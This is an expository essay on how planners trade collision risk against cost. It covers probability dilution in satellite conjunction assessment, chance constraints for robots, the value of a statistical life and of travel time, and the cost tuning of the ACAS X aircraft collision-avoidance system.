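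Researchers in control theory had earlier looked for plans that stay optimal when the robot reconsiders them later. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that constrained problems have this property if each decision depends on both the system's actual state and the probabilities of all its possible states at that time. This doesn't stop the robot from driving into the debris, because at the blockage the planner still counts the 99% of days on which the shortcut was clear, so the original policy remains optimal.

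### Satellites with poor tracking data

A bound on collision probability is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. Satellite operators have argued about this for years because their standard calculation can give a lower probability when the data get worse.

When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, an event called a conjunction, analysts estimate the distance at which they will pass and the uncertainty in that distance. The probability of collision is the chance that the true distance is smaller than the combined radius of the two objects. If the uncertainty is much larger than the objects and equal in every direction, the probability is about

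R²/(2σ²) × e^(−m²/(2σ²)),

where R is the combined radius, m the estimated miss distance and σ the standard deviation of the error. With a combined radius of 20 metres and an estimated miss distance of one kilometre, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation σ | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 1 in 50 million |
| 300 m | 1 in 120,000 |
| 707 m | 1 in 6,800 |
| 2 km | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10 km | 1 in 500,000 |

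The probability is low in the first two rows because the data show that the objects will miss, but in the last two because the objects could be almost anywhere, which analysts call dilution. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, illustrate the difference with two cars in a large car park. If the cars are known to be at opposite ends, they are not side by side. If nobody knows where they are, they are probably not side by side either, but only because any particular pair of cars rarely is.

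According to Hejduk and colleagues, operators typically move a satellite when the probability of collision reaches 1 in 10,000. If the tracking error is two kilometres, the formula gives a lower probability than that even when the estimated miss distance is zero. Operators using this threshold would therefore not move a satellite on a collision course unless the tracking improved.

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson made this criticism in 2019. C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020) quotes Balch's proposed standard for every conjunction: "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision." An operator could apply this standard by drawing a region that contains the true relative position with, for example, 95% confidence, and moving the satellite whenever the region touches the other object.

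*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that the low probability is not paradoxical. Someone who knows nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely, because few pairs of satellites collide. This is correct on average over many encounters if the stated uncertainty is accurate, but it doesn't help an operator find the rare pair that will collide. The post agrees that predicting rare events takes evidence, which here means better tracking.

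Hejduk and colleagues, who worked with NASA's conjunction assessment programme, object mainly to the workload. They examined about 11,000 conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft from 2017 and 2018, focusing on cases with diluted probabilities. They counted how many conjunctions would require a manoeuvre under the usual threshold, under Balch's approach, and under a compromise that shrinks the assumed uncertainty until the probability reaches its maximum. In the example above, that maximum is 1 in 6,800.

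| Time before closest approach | Usual probability | Maximum probability | No overlap with the 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

Manoeuvres interrupt scientific work and carry risks of their own, such as a stuck thruster. Hejduk and colleagues therefore recommend treating a diluted probability like any other and moving the satellite only when there is clear evidence of danger. They add that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, yet operators still launch satellites. This second argument is weaker, because unavoidable risks do not justify accepting one that a small manoeuvre would remove. The workload figures are more persuasive, and Hejduk and colleagues report that Balch also doubted whether the strict approach would work in practice.

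The 1 in 10,000 threshold was typical in 2019. Some services now report the maximum probability beside the usual one. Satcat's *Pc Dilution* documentation describes a conjunction service that does this and also flags diluted cases.

Ground robots face dilution mainly near small obstacles, such as poles or wires. If a robot expects to stop short of a long wall, more uncertainty about its position raises the computed chance of hitting the wall. Near a thin pole, enough uncertainty lowers the computed chance of a collision, so a plan that exceeds the bound could meet it if the robot had a worse position sensor.

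### Allowing for errors in the model

A more cautious planner compares the bound with the highest probability of failure that is plausible given the data, so poor data make it more careful. For example, under a 1% bound, it would not allow a route after 100 independent trips without a failure, because it would need about 300 such trips.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does this for robots that learn their transition probabilities from experience. A running total, such as accumulated damage, must stay within a budget with a stated probability. The paper works backwards through a table indexed by state, remaining budget and time to calculate an upper limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. This avoids testing policies one at a time, which would take too much data because runs that validate one policy don't certify another. The calculation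 rounds the budget down and each charge up, so rounding errors can only make the robot more careful.

The safety margins that Natraj and colleagues set from measured errors are reliable only if future planning problems come from the same distribution as the practice problems. If an operator calibrates a robot in one warehouse and moves it to another with a slippery floor, the guarantee no longer applies. Planners that guard against the worst case in a range of models have a similar weakness, because the designer must choose a range that includes the real world.

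These methods replace a hidden assumption with a stated one. They also make the robot more cautious, and with little data they may be unable to certify any plan.

### When no plan meets the bound

Ayton and Williams's program returns "no solution" if it finds no policy within the limit. This result is useful to an engineer who is still planning the mission and can change it, but it doesn't help a drone that is already above a lake in rising wind and must still choose where to fly.

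If no plan meets the bound, the planner can choose the one with the lowest probability of failure. But it will then accept any increase in cost for a tiny reduction in risk, just as it does when the probability of success is put first. A designer who wants to avoid this needs a penalty for these cases, even if a bound governs all the others.

Recursive limits make the problem more common, because they must hold after every possible sequence of events. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a gust pushes a drone into a corner from which every way out has a 5% risk. This adds 0.00005 percentage points to the mission's risk, but a 1% limit that must also hold in the corner would rule out the whole route.

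### Choosing the number and the period

Someone still has to choose the bound. Bordley and Pollock cite the concern that decision makers may have only a vague idea of the right level, and note that engineers commonly copy a value from earlier successful projects. People accepted that value before, but it may not suit a new product with different costs and dangers. Calculating the penalty that a bound implies, such as the 725 metres of driving in the Mars landing, helps the person choosing the bound check whether it is reasonable.

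Hejduk and colleagues say that choosing how much risk to accept is a human decision that involves as many non-technical factors as technical ones. They compare it to car safety. Heavier cars and much lower speed limits would save many lives, but society does not accept the expense and inconvenience.

The satellite threshold applies to each conjunction separately, so, as with rocket launches, the total risk it allows grows with the number of events. If all 11,000 conjunctions in the NASA data had had a collision probability just below 1 in 10,000, none would have required a manoeuvre, but the expected number of collisions would have been about 1.1. The real total was far lower because most of the conjunctions had a computed probability of effectively zero, which the threshold does not require.

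If a robot gets a fresh 1% risk allowance each time it replans, and it plans ten times during a mission, its total risk can approach 10%. The recursive method avoids this by deducting the risk already taken, even if nothing went wrong. A robot that took a 0.6% risk an hour ago then has 0.4% left, while an identical robot in the same place that took none still has the full 1%. It seems odd that the two should behave differently when they face the same dangers, but an operator who has promised to lose no more than 1% of missions has to accept this, because otherwise the total risk can exceed 1%.

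## When a penalty is the right tool

Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches a busy junction. It can scrape along a crash barrier until it stops, which is certain to cause $5,000 of damage, or carry on through the junction, with a 10% chance of a collision that would cost $500,000 on average.

A planner with a 1% bound on collision probability rejects both plans. If it then falls back on the plan with the lowest probability of collision, it drives into the junction. A planner that minimises expected cost is right to accept a certain collision with the barrier, because the expected cost is $5,000, compared with $50,000 for the junction. A designer could keep the bound by applying it only to serious collisions, but deciding which collisions are serious is already a judgement about cost.

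### What has to be true of the costs

The general case for penalties comes from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of a numerical score called utility. One of these conditions rules out infinite penalties. If someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a disaster, then some small enough chance of the disaster must be worth taking to get the good outcome instead of the middling one. People accept this kind of risk when they cross a road to collect a parcel. A planner with a chance constraint doesn't fit the theory, which is why a perfect camera could make its result worse.

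The theorem is about utility, while a planner adds up dollars, minutes or points. That total can represent utility only if the designer has counted every harm and converted them all correctly into one unit, and is neutral about risk, meaning indifferent between a gamble and getting its average for certain.

Designers can easily miss some of the harms of a collision. A penalty equal to the repair bill leaves out injuries to bystanders, the investigation and the weeks the fleet spends grounded. Penalties are probably too low more often than too high, because designers can easily measure the time and energy a robot uses on every run, while collisions are rare and their consequences vary.

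Some people object to converting a death into money or minutes at all. The usual reply is that any robot that moves at some risk to people already trades that risk against money or time, and that refusing to state the exchange rate only hides it. For example, the 1% bound in the Mars landing implied that the lander was worth 725 metres of driving. An exchange rate is therefore hard to avoid, but it doesn't follow that any particular rate is right.

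An operator with thousands of robots can reasonably be neutral about risk because its losses average out, but a small firm can't. Suppose a firm has $100,000 and its only robot has a 1% chance of causing a $90,000 loss. The expected loss is $900. If the firm cares equally about equal percentage changes in its capital, a common assumption in economics, it should pay up to about $2,280 to remove the risk. An expected-cost planner would need a penalty of about $228,000 to match that, over twice the actual loss. Expected utility theory allows for this, but no single penalty is right at every probability, because the firm would pay only $90,000 to avoid a certain loss of $90,000.

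### What a saved minute is worth

Knox and colleagues propose stating driving rewards in money, which requires prices for harm and for time. Governments publish both. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing a death at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, and at $13.7 million for 2024. These figures reflect what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a known person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average.

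Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal value of personal travel time as $21.80 per person-hour in 2024 dollars, or about 36 cents a minute. With the 2024 value for preventing a death, the break-even risk for one saved minute is

0.363 / 13,700,000 ≈ 0.000000027,

or about 1 in 38 million. The table compares this with the risks that smaller penalties accept, with one minute of travel as the unit of cost:

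| Penalty for a death, in minutes | Value in dollars | Added risk of death accepted to save one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 38 million (official values) | 13.7 million | 1 in 38 million |
| 10,000 | 3,630 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 363 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 36 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 0.36 | any, including certain death |

Most collisions kill nobody, so a collision can have a much lower penalty than a death. If one collision in 1,000 is fatal, deaths alone add $13,700 to the average cost of a collision, and a saved minute justifies an added collision risk of at most 1 in 38,000. By contrast, if the car makes ten decisions a second, the reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* deducts no more for a collision than for ten seconds of standing still, which is worth six cents of one passenger's time at the official rate.

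The official figures are not exact either. According to Caltrans, federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting, which would raise the acceptable risk to 1 in 19 million. The value of preventing a death has also risen by more than half since 2012, when it was $9.1 million. But these differences change the acceptable risk by a factor of about two, while a penalty of 100 minutes for a death is too low by a factor of nearly 400,000. Even a very rough price is enough for a designer to detect an error that large.

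### Who gains the minute and who bears the risk

When a car drives faster, its passenger saves time, but part of the risk falls on pedestrians, who save none. An expected-cost planner adds delay and risk together as if one person bore both. On a bus with 40 passengers, a one-minute delay adds up to 40 person-minutes, so the official values would justify exposing a pedestrian to a risk of 1 in 940,000 to avoid it. That is 40 times the risk they would justify for a car with one passenger, only because the bus carries more people.

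One defense of the calculation is that pedestrians are passengers on other days, and nearly everyone gains from faster travel in the long run. This is a fair answer for people who ride about as much as they walk, but a poor one for someone who lives beside the bus route and never takes the bus. The US launch rules address this problem by limiting the risk to each individual as well as the total risk. A penalty on total harm does not limit each individual's risk.

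The price of time also raises a question of fairness, because the US Department of Transportation sets it as a percentage of hourly income. If a planner applied that percentage to each passenger's income, it would accept more risk to pedestrians when carrying richer passengers. Using a single national figure avoids this.

The calculation also doesn't distinguish a small risk to many people from certain death for one. Taken literally, the official values imply that killing one identified pedestrian is acceptable if it saves a minute each for slightly more than 38 million passengers. A fleet that takes a 1-in-38-million risk on each of 38 million trips has the same expected number of deaths. Many people would accept the fleet's risk but not the killing. A designer who agrees with them needs a limit on the risk in each encounter as well as a collision penalty.

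### An aircraft warning system built from penalties

A designer who can't state the true cost of a collision can still choose a penalty by measuring the risk it produces. Developers of an aircraft warning system did this on a large scale.

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft becomes a threat. TCAS relies on a large collection of hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with the solution to an MDP. The MDP has a large cost for a near mid-air collision and small costs for alerting the pilots, for telling them to climb or descend faster, and for reversing an earlier instruction. A computer calculates the expected cost of each action by working backwards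 from the moment of possible collision, and stores the results in a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system consults the table once a second.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, give the costs for an early version:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
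| Instruction to climb or descend faster | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. By the break-even rule, ignoring the smaller costs, an alert is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of one by more than one percentage point. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for an instruction to descend, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for an instruction to climb, so the system told the pilot to descend.

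These were not true costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the values "somewhat arbitrarily", while keeping the cost of an alert low relative to that of a near mid-air collision. But the cost of an alert could not be zero. Michael Castle, an engineer advising the FAA, told a conference covered by the Flight Safety Foundation (2014) that a system that constantly alerted pilots would in theory be perfectly safe. In practice, too many alerts disrupt traffic, can send an aircraft towards a third one, and lead pilots to ignore the system.

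### Adjusting the costs against simulated encounters

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the cost of an alert from zero to one, kept the other costs fixed and ran 100,000 simulated encounters at each setting. They plotted the probability of avoiding a near mid-air collision against the probability of an alert. A designer can find the required level of safety on the curve and use the alert cost that achieves it with the fewest alerts, which is a way of searching for a multiplier by simulation.

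They also tested the system on encounters that differed from those it had planned for, using a traffic model built from nine months of radar recordings. The cautious version below plans for the worst of three assumptions about how much aircraft change their vertical speed:

| System | Cost of an alert | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | none | 113 | 92.9% |
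| Optimised | 0.01 | 8.75 | 93.2% |
| Optimised, cautious | 0.01 | 2.95 | 96.3% |
| Optimised, cautious | 0.10 | 29.0 | 83.1% |

Raising the cost of an alert tenfold made near mid-air collisions about ten times as frequent, and the system gave no alert in another 13% of encounters. The system was still about four times as safe as TCAS. These rates don't apply to ordinary flights, because nearly every simulated encounter was close enough to trigger an alert.

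Making the system acceptable to pilots took longer. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round, the developers ran the system on millions of encounters from the traffic model and on more than 100,000 real ones that had set off TCAS in busy US airspace. They compared the results with those of TCAS, which ACAS X had to equal or beat on every measure. Then they changed the costs behind the worst results.

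The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any second reversal infinite. The early versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more alerts that required a sharp climb or descent, so the developers added a cost that grew with the difference between the instructed vertical speed and the current one.

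After the ninth round, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. ACAS X gave at most half as many alerts as TCAS and about a third as many reversals. It missed one target, because it instructed pilots to climb or descend faster 6% more often than TCAS did. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest instruction that should be safe and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep converging.

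Once the developers have settled the costs, they can give every manufacturer the same table. Manufacturers then use the penalty only with the model, units and kind of traffic for which the developers measured its effects. A designer who uses it under other conditions has to measure the risk again.

### Situations missing from the tests

A tuned penalty can still go wrong in situations that the designers left out of the model. After six rounds of tuning, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that ACAS X had 47% less collision risk and gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. (They also write that safety improved by 54%, but their risk ratios of 0.0480 and 0.0896 mean that 54% of the risk remained.) During approaches to parallel runways, however, ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS, because the developers had not modelled these approaches. The developers later built a separate table for such approaches.

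A low average risk can also hide dangerous situations. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos reduced this problem by using dynamic programming to compute the probability of a near mid-air collision from each of the model's 8.7 million states. This took eight seconds, whereas simulation, at one minute per state, would have taken 17 years. A designer can use the result to find the starting states where that probability is high, as well as the average risk.

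Few ground robots have such favourable conditions. Their designers rarely have 100,000 recorded encounters, and a new building can differ from the old one more than one region of airspace differs from another. Deciding who should bear the risk is also easier in the air, because the passengers whose flight an alert disrupts are among the people it protects.

The risk ratios come from simulation, and airlines have been slow to adopt the system. The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022. By September 2023, nobody had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit, according to Maggard's FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). European law has allowed ACAS Xa since March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. ACAS Xa is the only version of ACAS X that EASA, the EU's aviation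 regulator, lists as equivalent to the current TCAS in European airspace. In 2026, the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and have airlines retrofit it to existing ones.

### A bound to exclude plans and a price to choose among the rest

ACAS X already combines finite costs with rules that exclude actions. The infinite cost rules out a second reversal, another rule stops two aircraft in an encounter from receiving instructions in the same direction, and below a set altitude the system gives no instructions. The system chooses among the remaining actions by cost. The infinite cost works here because the system can always avoid a second reversal, whereas an infinite cost on collisions can leave a robot parked.

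An exclusion can also be too broad. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a bill that would require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could give instructions at lower altitudes. The NTSB (2026) reported a simulation in which fitting a helicopter with a version of ACAS X still in development cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half, even though the airliner's altitude limits were unchanged.

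Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) note that regulators and operators are often wary of an optimised system because it seems complex and unpredictable, even if it does well in simulation. In their design, a simpler avoidance rule that people already trust controls the aircraft, and dynamic programming only adjusts the rule's parameters.

The planner by Serfling and colleagues combines a bound on collision probability, which none of the exclusions above provides, with a penalty on the remaining risk. It succeeded more often in crowded corridors than the planners it was compared with.

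A small example shows how the choice changes. Suppose a delivery robot has four routes, the designer estimates the cost of a collision at $2,000, and the operator sets a bound of 1%:

| Route | Ordinary cost | Collision risk | Expected cost with a $2,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 1.5% | $40 |
| B | $30 | 0.9% | $48 |
| C | $32 | 0.5% | $42 |
| D | $60 | 0% | $60 |

With the penalty alone, the planner selects A, whose risk exceeds the bound. With the bound alone, it selects B, because it gains nothing by reducing the risk below 1%. With both, it selects C, which costs $2 more than B and has slightly more than half the risk.

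If $2,000 is the full cost of a collision, the bound only does harm, because C's expected cost is $2 higher than A's. If a collision actually costs $4,000, A's expected cost is $70 and C's is $52, so the bound saves $18 per trip. If it costs $500, the expected costs are $17.50 and $34.50, so the bound wastes $17. An operator who suspects that the estimate is too low, perhaps because it covers only repairs, therefore has a reason to add the bound even if no legal limit requires it.
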